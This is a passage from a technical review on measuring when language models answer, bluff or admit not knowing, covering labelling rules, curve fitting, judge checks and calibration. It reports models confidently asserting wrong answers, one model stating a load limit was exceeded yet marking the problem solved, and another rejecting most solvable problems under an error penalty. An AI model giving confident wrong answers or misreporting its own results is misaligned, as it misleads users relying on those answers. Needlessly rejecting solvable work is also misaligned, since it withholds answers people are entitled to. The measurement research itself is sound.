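- Weak: the right field with no specific detail, or a matching detail with a neighbouring field that isn't on the list.
- Wrong: a field that isn't on the list, or confident details that contradict the file or don't appear in it.
- Refusal: an admission, an expression of uncertainty or a decision not to answer.

This makes lucky guesses much less valuable, but two of the boundaries are unclear. A reply with the right field, the right university and two invented papers fits both "strong" and "wrong". A real but minor paper might also count as invented, since the file lists only five top papers and five main co-authors. The refusal label combines admissions with hedged answers and policy refusals, so Li's refusal counts can't be used directly in an attempt curve.

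### Rules for the hard cases

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by labelling replies in more detail than the final curve needs and combining the labels afterwards. The table applies such a scheme to one of Li's questions, the founding year of Hunan Normal University, for which the stored answer is 1938.

| Reply | Label | Place on the attempt curve |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | Admission | Not an attempt |
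| "1952." | Wrong assertion | Attempt |
| "I think 1938, but I'm not sure." | Hedged, correct | Attempt |
| "Perhaps 1952, but please check." | Hedged, wrong | Attempt, but not a wrong assertion |
| "The late 1930s." | Partly correct | Attempt |
| "I can't help with that request." | Policy refusal | Left out, with its rate reported |
| Nothing, half a sentence, or two different years | Invalid | Left out, with its rate reported |
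| "1938", plus a founder who never existed | Correct, with invented detail | Attempt |

The attempt rate at each level is then the number of attempts divided by the total number of attempts and admissions. If many replies fall outside both groups, as with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rate is based only on the remaining replies, which are unrepresentative. Recalculating it with all the excluded replies counted as attempts, and then with all of them counted as admissions, shows how far the rate could vary. For Qwen2.5-1.5B in zones A–C, the results are 88% and 17%, which are too far apart to place a point on a curve.

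Studies disagree most about how to class hedged answers. Şenol and colleagues count them as restraint, alongside admissions. *REIN* (2026), a study of how to train models to decline, treats a reply that combines an admission with an answer as invalid. This report counts hedged answers as attempts because the model has given an answer that a grader can check. A hedged wrong answer comes with a warning, so it isn't a wrong assertion and needs its own band on the graph. Drawing the attempt curve a second time with hedges counted as admissions shows how much the midpoint depends on this choice. As in *REIN*, only the final answer should count, not doubts in the reasoning before it.

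To handle partly correct answers, a question should state how precise the answer must be. *AA-Omniscience* gives these answers a separate label, so a reply of 25 is partly correct if the reference value is 24.8. *Composition Collapse* (2026), a study of whether models can combine facts they know, is stricter and counts a year alone as wrong if the question asks for a month and year. It also marks admissions of not knowing a real fact as incorrect, so its scores alone can't separate admissions from wrong answers.

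If a reply gets the tested fact right but invents a detail, it should be classed as a wrong assertion only if the question asked for that detail. Otherwise the reply still counts as correct, and a separate flag can record the invention. Li's researcher questions also test the supporting detail, so an invented paper should count against the reply even when the field is right.

Researchers should decide how to grade malformed replies before they see any results. The strict grader in *Know2Guess* treats any text without a decision label as an attempted answer, so a plain "I don't know" in the wrong format counts as a wrong answer. In the study by Şenol and colleagues, a provider cut off a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers mid-sentence but reported that the requests had succeeded. The study's grading rules counted these fragments as answers. The model ranks from sixth to fifteenth out of 15 depending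 on how the fragments are treated, and the researchers left it out of the main analysis.

### EHQ-3000

Şenol and colleagues used four kinds of question that the model should not be able to answer, with 750 of each. The first kind asks about invented people, places and works, the second about events after the model's training data ends, and the third about real but very obscure facts. The fourth supplies a short document with one value blacked out and asks for that value. Models gave correct, unqualified answers to 23.6% of the questions about obscure facts, so some of those facts were not obscure enough.

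The study reports three scores. Restraint is the share of replies that are admissions or hedges. The second score is one minus the share of unqualified false assertions. The third is confidence alignment, which measures how closely the model's stated confidence, requested in a separate turn, matches its accuracy on the questions it answered without a hedge. The overall score, called EHQ, gives them weights of 30%, 45% and 25%, which the researchers chose according to how harmful they consider each kind of failure. These are the results for five of the 14 models in the main analysis:

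| Model | Restraint | Avoiding false assertions | Confidence alignment | EHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The four Claude models, from Anthropic, took the top four places. If hedges count as admissions, the conditional wrong rate is 18% for Claude 5 Sonnet and 70% for GPT-4o mini. The newer model had the higher EHQ in all four pairs of older and newer models, by 0.05 on average, but four pairs are too few to establish a trend.

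The first two scores are nearly the same measurement. They differ only by the share of correct, unqualified answers, which is zero by design on the invented subjects and blacked-out values, and they correlate at 0.99 across the models. Confidence alignment is more distinct. GPT-5.4-mini rarely holds back but has the second-best alignment of the 14, while Claude 4.5 Haiku holds back most and has unremarkable alignment. The correlation between restraint and alignment is 0.33, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.67, so 14 models are too few to show whether the two are related.

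A model that declined every question would get a perfect score for restraint. To check for this, the researchers put the missing values back into 259 of the documents. The models then answered 99.2% of the questions correctly, so in that part of the test they were clearly responding to the missing information. The other three kinds of question had no such control. The four kinds also don't form a difficulty scale, so EHQ-3000 mostly measures how far the attempt curve falls once the model no longer knows the answers, and can't locate the curve's midpoint.

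### Checking the judge against people

All of these scores came from fixed text rules, which Şenol and colleagues then compared with human labels. They drew 560 replies, ten per model for each kind of question. Two people labelled them without seeing the model's name, the automatic label or each other's decisions. The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

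Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two people had a kappa of 0.913 on the four labels. The rules had a kappa of 0.414 against the final human labels, and 0.667 when they only had to separate restraint from unqualified answers. They were particularly poor at recognising hedges.

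The rules mostly erred toward understating restraint, which they put 0.139 too low on average. The understatement was about 0.06 for the Claude models and 0.17 for the others, a difference of 0.116, so some of Claude's lead in the table comes from the grading. The researchers looked for this difference between model families only after seeing the results. When they recalculated EHQ from the human labels, the same four models stayed on top and no model moved more than three places.

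Language models can class answers better than fixed rules. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports a check of a Qwen model that used a version of the SimpleQA grading instructions. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the model agreed with the reference labels 97.1% of the time (kappa 0.95), compared with 83.8% for a rule-based grader. On another 60 replies, picked because the two graders disagreed, the model matched the labels 86.7% of the time and the rules 10%. A random sample contains mostly easy replies, so it helps to add disputed ones and report them separately. One of the two blind raters was a language model, which makes the result weaker than a comparison with two people.

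Li puts the error rate of the judge in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* at 0.1–0.2%, based on a manual audit. Even an audit that finds no errors needs about 1,500 labelled replies to rule out a rate above 0.2% with 95% confidence.

The sample should cover every model and every level of difficulty, because an overall agreement rate can hide errors concentrated near the midpoint. The annotator for *Composition Collapse* judged each case blind, then re-examined disagreements with the automatic verdict in view. Re-examination is a good way to find patterns of error, but seeing the verdict may sway the annotator, so the first, blind labels should be kept.

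### How labelling errors move the midpoint

For the attempt curve, two error rates matter. Let *a* be the share of real admissions that the judge labels as answers, and *b* the share of real answers that it labels as admissions. The observed curve is then

$$A_{\text{obs}}(d) = (1-b)\,A(d) + a\,(1-A(d))$$

If the true attempt curve is S-shaped with slope *s*, as in the one-parameter model where *s* is 1, the point at which the observed curve crosses one half moves towards harder questions by

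$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{s}\,\ln\frac{0.5-b}{0.5-a}$$

Suppose the judge mistakes 5% of admissions for wrong answers and makes no errors the other way. With a slope of 1, the midpoint moves by only 0.11 units. With a slope of 0.25, as for a model that shifts gradually from answering to admitting ignorance, the same 5% moves it by 0.42 units. If the two error rates are equal, the midpoint does not move and the curve only looks flatter. A judge with a high agreement rate can therefore shift the midpoint more than a less accurate judge whose error rates are equal.

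The bias in the EHQ-3000 grading would be large on this scale. If the rules understated restraint near the midpoint as much as they did in the human-labelled sample, and the slope were 1, the admission midpoint would move by about 0.2 units for the Claude models and 0.7 for the others, so a Claude model and another model that behaved identically would appear about half a unit apart.

Researchers can undo the shift if they know both error rates:

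$$A(d) = \frac{A_{\text{obs}}(d) - a}{1 - a - b}$$

The correction works only where those rates hold. Hedges and half-answers may well be more common near the limit of a model's knowledge than at either end of the scale, so the human-labelled sample should include plenty of replies from that region for each model.

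## Fitting the curves

Labeling the replies gives three counts for each model at each level of difficulty: correct answers, wrong assertions and admissions of not knowing. Fitting a curve summarizes these counts as a midpoint and a slope, and reduces the noise from individual questions. It also requires assuming a shape for the curve, and where there are few questions, that assumption can affect the midpoint more than the data do.

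### Floors, ceilings and slopes

The one-parameter curve falls all the way from 1 to 0, but real curves often level off before either end. The full psychometric function allows for this:

$$P(d) = g + (1 - g - l)\,F(d), \qquad F(d) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-s(m - d))}$$

Here *m* is the midpoint of the S-shaped part and *s* is its slope. The guessing rate *g* is the share of questions the model gets right when it knows nothing, and is the curve's floor. The lapse rate *l* is the share it misses through slips on questions it knows, so the ceiling is 1 − *l*. A test with four answer options has a guessing rate of about 0.25. Open questions usually have a much lower rate, but we shouldn't assume it is zero, since SmolLM2-360M got 18% on IKP's hardest tier.

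Leaving out the lapse rate can distort the slope. For a model with its midpoint at tier 4 and a steep slope of 3, the formula without lapses predicts about one miss in 8,000 tier 1 questions. If the model misses one of 200, the fit can only account for that miss by flattening the whole curve, even though nothing has changed near the midpoint. Including a lapse rate of half a percent accounts for the miss without changing the slope.

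Floors and ceilings also create two candidates for the midpoint, *m* and the difficulty at which K reaches one half. With *g* = 0.25 and *l* = 0.05, K is 60% at *m*. If the slope is 1.2, K falls to one half about half a tier later. The knowledge midpoint is the difficulty at which K reaches one half, so it is higher on a multiple-choice test than on an open test of the same facts.

Item response theory has a similar extension. The two-parameter model gives each question *j* a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones:

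$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a_j(\theta_i - b_j))}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the ability of model *i* and $b_j$ is the difficulty of question *j*. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) also uses a three-parameter version, which adds a guessing floor for each question. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses a four-parameter version, which also adds a ceiling.

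Since $a_j$ describes a question and *s* describes the model under test, a researcher can use both formulas in turn, first estimating every $b_j$ from a pool of other models and then fitting *m* and *s* for the model under test with those values as the difficulty scale. Slopes from different studies may need converting first. For example, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) multiplies the exponent by 1.702, a convention that makes the reported discriminations smaller.

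### One model for three outcomes

The attempt curve and the accuracy curve, which together determine all three shares, can both take the logistic form:

$$A(d) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-s_A(m_A - d))}, \qquad C(d) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-s_C(m_C - d))}$$

$$\text{correct} = A\,C, \qquad \text{wrong} = A\,(1 - C), \qquad \text{admitted} = 1 - A$$

Two midpoints and two slopes then describe the whole pattern. The admission midpoint is $m_A$. The other midpoint, $m_C$, is the knowledge midpoint only if C = K, which requires that, at a given difficulty, the model is no more likely to admit ignorance on questions it would have missed than on those it would have answered correctly. Otherwise K needs a separate fit to the forced-answer run. If hedged wrong answers are common, the wrong share needs to be split further.

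Psychometricians call this a tree model because it divides the outcomes one branch at a time. *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) notes that most such models give the respondent a separate trait at each branch, which here would be willingness to answer and accuracy. *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019) points out that the outcomes then aren't ordered along a single trait. That suits these data, since a wrong assertion doesn't fall between an admission and a correct answer.

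*Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) provides a precedent with people. It applies a tree model to the decisions of examiners, who can judge a sample to be of no value, call a comparison inconclusive or reach a conclusion. The tree model fitted these decisions better than the alternative models, which required the outcomes to be ordered.

None of the reviewed studies fits both curves to all three outcomes of a language model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fits something close to the attempt curve. It models the chance of declining a multiple-choice question as a logistic function of the question's difficulty and the model's confidence in its answer in an earlier phase. The fit gives the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or decline, which is an admission midpoint on a scale of confidence. The difficulty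 score is GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs, so it is circular when the model being tested is GPT-4o.

### A cautious model and a bold one

Two invented models with identical knowledge show how the formulas work. Let logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). Both models have K = logistic(1.2(4 − *d*)) and C = K over seven tiers, treated for simplicity as equally spaced. The cautious model has A = logistic(1.5(5 − *d*)), and the bold model has A = logistic(1.5(9 − *d*)).

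In tier 5, for example, the cautious model attempts 50% of the questions and gets 23% of those attempts right. It therefore answers 12% of all questions correctly and 38% wrongly, and admits ignorance on the other 50%. The same calculation for every tier gives these percentages, which may not add up to 100 because of rounding:

| Tier | K | Cautious: correct | Cautious: wrong | Cautious: admitted | Bold: correct | Bold: wrong | Bold: admitted |
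|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 97 | 3 | 0 | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 92 | 91 | 8 | 1 | 92 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 77 | 73 | 22 | 5 | 77 | 23 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 41 | 41 | 18 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 23 | 12 | 38 | 50 | 23 | 77 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 17 | 82 | 8 | 91 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 95 | 3 | 93 | 5 |
| Average | 50 | 45 | 19 | 36 | 50 | 49 | 1 |

Up to tier 3, the models are hard to tell apart. The cautious model's wrong assertions then peak at 41% in tier 4 and fall to 5% in tier 7, because it stops answering soon after its knowledge runs out. The bold model's wrong assertions keep rising, to 93%.

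The net score is one of a few summary numbers that can be calculated from the formulas and the averages. A correct answer scores one point, an admission scores zero, and a wrong assertion loses *w* points, where *w* is the error penalty. The average net score is therefore the share of correct answers minus *w* times the share of wrong assertions.

| | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge midpoint | 4 | 4 |
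| Admission midpoint | 5 | 9 |
| Gap between them | 1 | 5 |
| Conditional wrong rate | 35% | 98% |
| Net score, *w* = 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Net score, *w* = 1 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

The bold model scores higher when errors carry no penalty, but a penalty of one point per error cancels nearly all the points it gained. It answers another 35% of the questions compared with the cautious model, getting about 5% right and 30% wrong. These extra answers raise its score only if the penalty *w* is below about 0.16, roughly a sixth of the credit for a correct answer. Above that, the cautious model ranks higher.

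The penalty *w* also determines when an answer is worth giving. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering scores *p* − *w*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* exceeds *w*/(1 + *w*). At *w* = 1 the cut-off is 50%, which is both models' accuracy in tier 4. Even the cautious model answers too often by this standard. A model with the same knowledge that answered everything in tiers 1–3 and nothing beyond would score 0.33, compared with the cautious model's 0.26.

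The conditional wrong rate depends heavily on which questions are in the test. The cautious model's rate is 84% over the three easiest tiers and 21% over the three hardest, though its curves are the same in both cases. The model rarely admits ignorance on easy questions, so most of its few failures there are wrong assertions. Two models' rates are comparable only when measured on the same mix of difficulties.

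### Other ways to divide the outcomes

A multinomial model treats the three outcomes as equal alternatives instead of branches. For outcome *k* at difficulty *d*, it has the form

$$P_k(d) = \frac{\exp(u_k + v_k d)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j + v_j d)}$$

In educational testing, the same formula, with ability in place of difficulty, is called Bock's nominal response model. *HITSnDIFFs* (2024) points out that this model is exactly multinomial logistic regression. Only differences between the outcomes' parameters matter, so with three outcomes the model has four free parameters, as many as the tree.

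The tree and the multinomial both make the log ratio of correct to wrong answers linear in *d*, but they treat admissions differently. The tree makes the log ratio of attempts to admissions linear, while the multinomial does so for correct answers to admissions and for wrong answers to admissions. In the cautious model above, the log ratio of correct answers to admissions falls by 1.6 between tiers 1 and 2 but by 2.6 between tiers 6 and 7. A multinomial fit would have to make those steps equal. Predicting replies to questions left out of the fit is a fair test of which formula suits real data better. The tree is easier to interpret, because the admission midpoint is one of its parameters.

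*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the nominal model to 189 language models and 31,554 multiple-choice questions, using the probability each language model assigned to every answer option. The adapted version adds terms for how sharply a language model concentrates its probability and for any preference for an option's position in the list. Another term shifts the predictions towards the language model's own guessing habits as a question becomes too hard for it, whereas the psychometric function has a fixed floor. On held-out data, the adapted version predicted whether answers were right or wrong with 84.0% accuracy, against 82.3% for the best right-or-wrong model in the comparison. It has no category for admissions of not knowing.

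The nominal model's fit can come out reversed when the correct outcome isn't specified, so that choosing the correct answer indicates poor understanding. *Quantitatively ranking incorrect responses to multiple-choice questions using item response theory* (2019) reports that this sometimes happened on a physics test for students. A nested version avoids this problem. *Comparing item response theory models for ranking incorrect response options* (2024) describes it as a two-parameter model for the correct answer combined with a nominal model for everything else.

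For the three outcomes here, the nested version would first separate correct replies from the rest, then divide the rest into wrong assertions and admissions. The second curve would be the conditional wrong rate at each difficulty, which is convenient when bluffing is the main interest. But the curve of correct answers would mix knowledge with willingness to answer, which separate A and C curves are meant to distinguish.

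### Estimating the curves from replies

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed replies most probable. If $n_c$, $n_w$ and $n_a$ are the numbers of correct, wrong and admitted replies at each difficulty, the logarithm of that probability is, apart from a constant,

$$\ell = \sum_d \left[(n_c + n_w)\ln A + n_a \ln(1 - A)\right] + \sum_d \left[n_c \ln C + n_w \ln(1 - C)\right]$$

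The attempt curve appears only in the first sum and the accuracy curve only in the second. Researchers can therefore fit each curve with an ordinary logistic regression, using all the replies to compare attempts with admissions for the first curve, and only the attempts to compare right answers with wrong ones for the second. A forced-answer run needs a third regression, for K.

Because C depends only on attempted questions, a cautious model provides little data in the hardest tiers. With 200 questions per tier, the cautious model above attempts only about nine in tier 7. Even if all nine answers are wrong, the 95% interval for its accuracy there extends up to 30%.

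The bold model would admit ignorance only about 12 times in 1,400 questions, mostly in tier 7. Its admission midpoint of 9 lies two tiers beyond the last question, so estimating it requires assuming that A keeps its logistic shape beyond the tested tiers. Even if it does, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 1.5 tiers either side, compared with 0.1 for the cautious model. It would be more honest to report that the midpoint lies beyond tier 7 and that the model still attempts 95% of tier 7 questions.

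When difficulty is only ranked, as with IKP's tiers, researchers can report a bracket instead of a fitted midpoint. The bracket is the pair of neighbouring tiers between which the curve crosses one half. Before finding it, researchers can smooth out small reversals with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never rises with difficulty.

Bootstrapping is a practical way to estimate the uncertainty. The researcher draws a new set of questions at random from each tier, allowing repeats, and refits the curves. After several hundred rounds, the middle 95% of the resulting midpoints forms the interval. The researcher has to draw each question with all its replies, because replies to the same question resemble each other. If a model answers each of 100 questions ten times and the correlation between replies to the same question is 0.8, the 1,000 replies carry about as much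 information as 122 independent ones. To compare two models, the researcher should use the same questions for both in each draw, so that luck in the choice of questions partly cancels out.

The bootstrap fails when a kind of reply never occurs. If a model makes no admissions on 20 questions, every resample also contains none, so the interval has zero width. A Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, instead runs from 0 to 16%.

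### Repeated answers and probabilities

Asking a question several times yields a share of correct answers, such as 0.7, instead of a single right or wrong. Takayama and Shimizu use a fractional-response model for such data. It also accepts the probability that a language model assigns to the correct option, where the provider reveals it. They assume only that the expected value of each response follows the two-parameter curve, and fit it with the same formula as for right-or-wrong answers. Since that formula isn't a true probability distribution for fractions, they calculate standard errors from the scatter in the data. For the standard error of a language model's ability, they group all responses to the same question, much as in a bootstrap by question.

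In simulations, adding models that supplied probabilities improved the estimates of question difficulty more efficiently than adding models that supplied only right-or-wrong answers. If every observation counted equally, adding noisy right-or-wrong answers to already precise probabilities could make the estimates worse.

The method can combine the two kinds of data only if they measure the same tendency. The probability a model assigns to an option letter under one prompt may not match how often it answers correctly after reasoning under another prompt. When Takayama and Shimizu combined results from two public leaderboards on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, they found systematic shifts in ability between the leaderboards' procedures.

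For the three-outcome model, one can fit A to the share of repeats in which the language model attempts each question, and C to the share of those attempts that are right, weighting each question in the fit of C by its number of attempts.

### Several subjects on one scale

Fitting a single curve to all subjects means assuming that a model's knowledge runs out at about the same difficulty in each. Suppose a model's midpoint is tier 2 for computer scientists and tier 6 for geography, with a steep slope of 3 in both. On a test with equal numbers of questions from each subject, its accuracy would be 75% in tier 2, 52% in tier 3, 50% in tier 4, 48% in tier 5 and 25% in tier 6. The combined midpoint would be tier 4, where the model knows nearly all the geography and almost none of the computer scientists. The slope of a logistic fit would also be gentle, even though the slope for each subject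 is steep.

A scale shared across benchmarks can hide a real change in one of them. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Amber-6.7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell as training went on. Its estimated ability rose on a single scale fitted across all the paper's benchmarks, because the fit gave more weight to the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general trend. A separate scale for each benchmark worked best overall, and allowing two to five abilities within a benchmark did not consistently improve results. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* splits the data further, with a separate fit for each of 53 combinations of test, language and subject area.

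*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) keeps one scale but also gives each model and each question a position in a shared space. The predicted chance of a correct answer falls as the distance between the model and the question grows. A cluster of questions close to one family of models and far from another would be a sign that the test covers more than one kind of knowledge.

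Fitting each subject separately leaves fewer questions for estimating each curve. One compromise is to give each subject its own midpoint but use the same slope for all of them, after checking that the slopes look similar for subjects with plenty of data.

### Questions that do not fit

The fit can also help find wrong entries in the answer key. Stronger models should agree with a correct entry more often, so if agreement falls as models get stronger, the entry is probably wrong or the question has no single best answer.

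Land and Bikel turned this idea into a test and applied it to 114 models and 20,986 questions with fixed answer options, drawn from seven benchmarks. They fitted each question's curve twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and flagged the question if the curve with a ceiling of 0 fit the answers better. Estimating the ceiling instead of fixing it worked less well, because most estimates clustered at 0 or 1 and some fits settled on a poor solution.

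Of the 200 questions with the strongest signal, 95% had wrong answer keys, excluding questions with no clear best answer. Across all 874 flagged questions, 81% had a wrong key or were a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. GPT-5.4 assigned these labels by weighing several strong models' judgements, so the figures measure agreement with other models more than with human experts. A much simpler check, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key, reached 91.5% on its own top 200, so a small benchmark could reasonably start with that.

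The test needs adjusting for factual questions that a model may decline. AIMS counts refusals as wrong in its IKP results, so if strong models decline an obscure question that a few weak models guess correctly, the results look the same as if the answer key were wrong. Running the test on forced answers or treating admissions of not knowing as missing data avoids this confusion.

It also can't help when every model misses a question, because the results then show no trend with ability. Land and Bikel left out 1,685 questions on which all the text-generating models gave the same answer, and separately examined the ones all the models got wrong. A benchmark's hardest tier contains many such questions by design, so these questions still need to be checked against outside sources.

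Flagged questions can also reveal unusual models. One reward model (a model trained to score other models' answers) agreed with the wrong answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them.

### Beams and disks with a known limit

Nobody can say in advance exactly how obscure a fact must be before a model should decline to answer. *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) used engineering problems where the correct boundary is known. It tested 12 models, in 4,860 calls, on problems about loaded steel beams and spinning turbine disks. For every design, Yang and Wang used two independent methods to calculate the load at which the beam collapses or the speed at which the disk bursts. They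 then set the stated load or speed a known percentage below or above that limit.

Beyond the limit, at least one of the requested quantities has no valid value, and the model should return the status "cannot solve". That status covers inability as well as impossibility, so it isn't quite an admission of ignorance. The scale also runs in the opposite direction from a difficulty scale, because a larger violation should be easier to notice. For a violation of size *x*, Yang and Wang fitted

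$$P(\text{reject}) = \gamma + (1 - \gamma - \lambda)\,\Phi\left(\frac{\log_{10} x - \log_{10} \mu}{s}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which looks much like the logistic. The false-alarm rate γ is the share of solvable problems that the model rejects, and the lapse rate λ is the share of impossible ones it misses however large the violation. The midpoint is μ, and *s* is now a width, so a small value means a steep curve. These are some of the fits, with 95% intervals in brackets:

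| Model and problems | Impossible, rejected | Solvable, rejected | Result of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, beams | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 | Midpoint below 0.01%, not estimable |
| Fable 5.1, beams, closely spaced violations | 23 of 30 | 0 of 30 | Midpoint 0.07% (0.035–0.072%) |
| Opus 4.8, disks | 5 of 18 | 0 of 18 | Midpoint 2.6% (1.2–4.2%) |
| Opus 4.8, disks, with error penalty | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | Midpoint below 0.3%, not estimable |
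| Opus 5, beams | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Lapse rate 0.75 (0–1), no usable midpoint |
| Haiku 5.5, beams, with error penalty | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | False-alarm rate 0.78 (0.63–0.90) |

Only seven of the 46 fits produced a numerical midpoint, and six of those gave only an upper bound on the width. For example, Fable 5.1 rejected none of the six beams that were 0.03% over the limit and all six that were 0.1% over. The midpoint must lie between those levels, but any sufficiently steep curve fits equally well. Because the fits determine so little, Yang and Wang base their claims on the counts and on brackets like this one.

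A lapse rate near 1 and a midpoint far beyond the largest violation both predict Opus 5's result on beams, so the fit can't distinguish between them. The bold model in the invented example has the same problem, because the test ends before its attempt curve falls.

Invalid replies can also look like a threshold. Gemini 4 Argon's fitted midpoint for beams was about 4%, but the fit mainly describes where its calls failed. In 15 of its 17 misses, the call ended without an answer, mostly at the time limit.

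With the error penalty in the table, models lost nine points for a wrong answer and were told to answer only when more than 90% confident. Under this penalty, Opus 4.8 rejected all the impossible disks and none of the solvable ones. Without the penalty, Haiku 5.5 had rejected 7 of 20 impossible beams and none of the 20 solvable ones. With it, Haiku 5.5 rejected far more of the impossible beams, but also 16 of the solvable ones. The results on impossible problems alone would have suggested that both models' judgement had improved greatly.

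To measure ability separately, Yang and Wang asked each model to calculate only the limit. Every model's median error was at most 0.014%, about 700 times smaller than a 10% violation. Yet Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected at most two of 20 impossible beams, some of which were 30% over the limit. On a new set of designs, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible ones when asked only whether the stated load or speed was feasible. When asked for full answers in one format, it accepted 21 of the same 40. In ten of those 21 replies, it stated that the limit had been exceeded but still reported the problem as solved.

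Some of the gap came from the format. A single status covered all the answers to a beam problem, so rejecting the problem meant giving up three valid answers along with the impossible one. On the original beams, clearer wording about when to decline raised Opus 5's rejections from 3 to 10 of 20, and a separate status for each answer raised them to 14. On new designs, separate statuses brought no consistent gain. The original beam problems also left one engineering assumption unstated, but after Yang and Wang stated it and declared the data exact, Opus 5 still accepted 15 of the 20 impossible beams.

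## Judging calibration from the curves

A model's attempt curve can fall as questions get harder even if the model can't tell which individual questions it can answer. It may have learned that it tends to get questions about obscure towns wrong, and decline a fixed share of them regardless of which towns it has facts about. The cautious model in the invented example behaves this way. Within each tier, its admissions are spread at random across questions it could and couldn't answer. Over all seven tiers it still gets 70% of its attempts right, compared with 50% when it has to answer everything, because it attempts fewer questions in the hard tiers.

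That sort of caution spares users many wrong answers. But anyone with the difficulty scale could get the same result by blocking the hardest tiers, so the caution isn't evidence that the model can tell which questions it knows the answer to.

### Comparing questions of equal difficulty

To look for that ability, hold difficulty fixed and compare accuracy when attempted, C, with forced-answer accuracy, K. The two are equal if admissions have nothing to do with knowledge. If the admissions are perfectly placed, the model gives up the questions it would get wrong before any that it would get right. It then keeps all its correct answers as long as it attempts at least as many questions as it knows, so C = K/A. If it attempts fewer, every attempt is correct and C is 1. In short,

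$$C_{\text{unrelated}} = K, \qquad C_{\text{perfect}} = \min(1,\; K/A)$$

In the cautious model's tier 4, K is 0.50 and A is 0.82, so C could rise from 50% to 61%. Wrong assertions would then fall from 41% of all questions to 32%, with no change in either curve. If C were below K, it would mean that the model tends to decline the questions it knows.

The measured C can be reported as a share of the distance between those two values:

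$$\text{placement} = \frac{C - K}{\min(1, K/A) - K}$$

The score is 0 for random admissions and 1 for perfect ones. It's most informative where the model knows the answers to some of the questions and declines a fair number. In tier 1, the cautious model attempts nearly everything, so the two values almost coincide and the score is mostly noise.

An equivalent check uses individual questions. It compares the accuracy of the forced answers on questions the model attempted when it was allowed to decline with their accuracy on questions it declined. With 200 questions in tier 4, the cautious model would attempt about 164 and decline 36. The 95% margin on the difference would be about 18 percentage points, so one tier is rarely enough. Researchers can average the differences across tiers, but pooling all the questions would bring back the effect of difficulty.

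All of this assumes that permission to decline leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. The assumption fails if the model reasons for longer in one run, or if the grader marks one answer format more accurately. A larger share of correct answers in the optional run than in the forced run suggests such a problem, as with Llama-3-8B in the Know2Guess study. Asking for a guess straight after an admission is also risky, because a model that has just written "I don't know" may guess carelessly. That would lower its forced accuracy on those questions and make its admissions look better placed than they are.

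Questions in the same tier can also look different from one another. If a model declines questions about founding years more often than questions about capitals, and also gets them wrong more often, C will exceed K without any knowledge of particular facts. A stricter test is whether the model's admissions predict its own errors better than other models' admissions do, or better than a classifier given only the wording of the questions.

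### Sensitivity and willingness to answer

A listener who reports a tone on every trial never misses one, and nobody would call that good hearing. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well the listener tells tones from silence (sensitivity) from how readily the listener says yes (the criterion). For a language model, the "tone" is a question it would answer correctly. The hit rate H is the share of those questions that it attempts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share that it attempts of the questions it would get wrong. Both follow from the curves at a given difficulty:

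$$H = \frac{A\,C}{K}, \qquad F = \frac{A\,(1-C)}{1-K}$$

The theory supposes that each question gives the model some amount of evidence that it knows the answer, and that the model answers when the evidence exceeds its criterion. In the simplest version, the evidence has a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of question. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

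where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations. Sensitivity is *d*′, and a higher *c* means more reluctance to answer. If C equals K, H equals F and *d*′ is zero, however many questions the model declines.

A stricter criterion lowers both H and F. Plotting H against F for many criteria gives the ROC curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model knows comes with more evidence than a randomly chosen one it doesn't, so an area of 0.5 is no better than chance. If the evidence is normally distributed, the curve becomes a straight line on *z* scales. Its slope is the standard deviation of the evidence when answers are wrong divided by the standard deviation when they are right.

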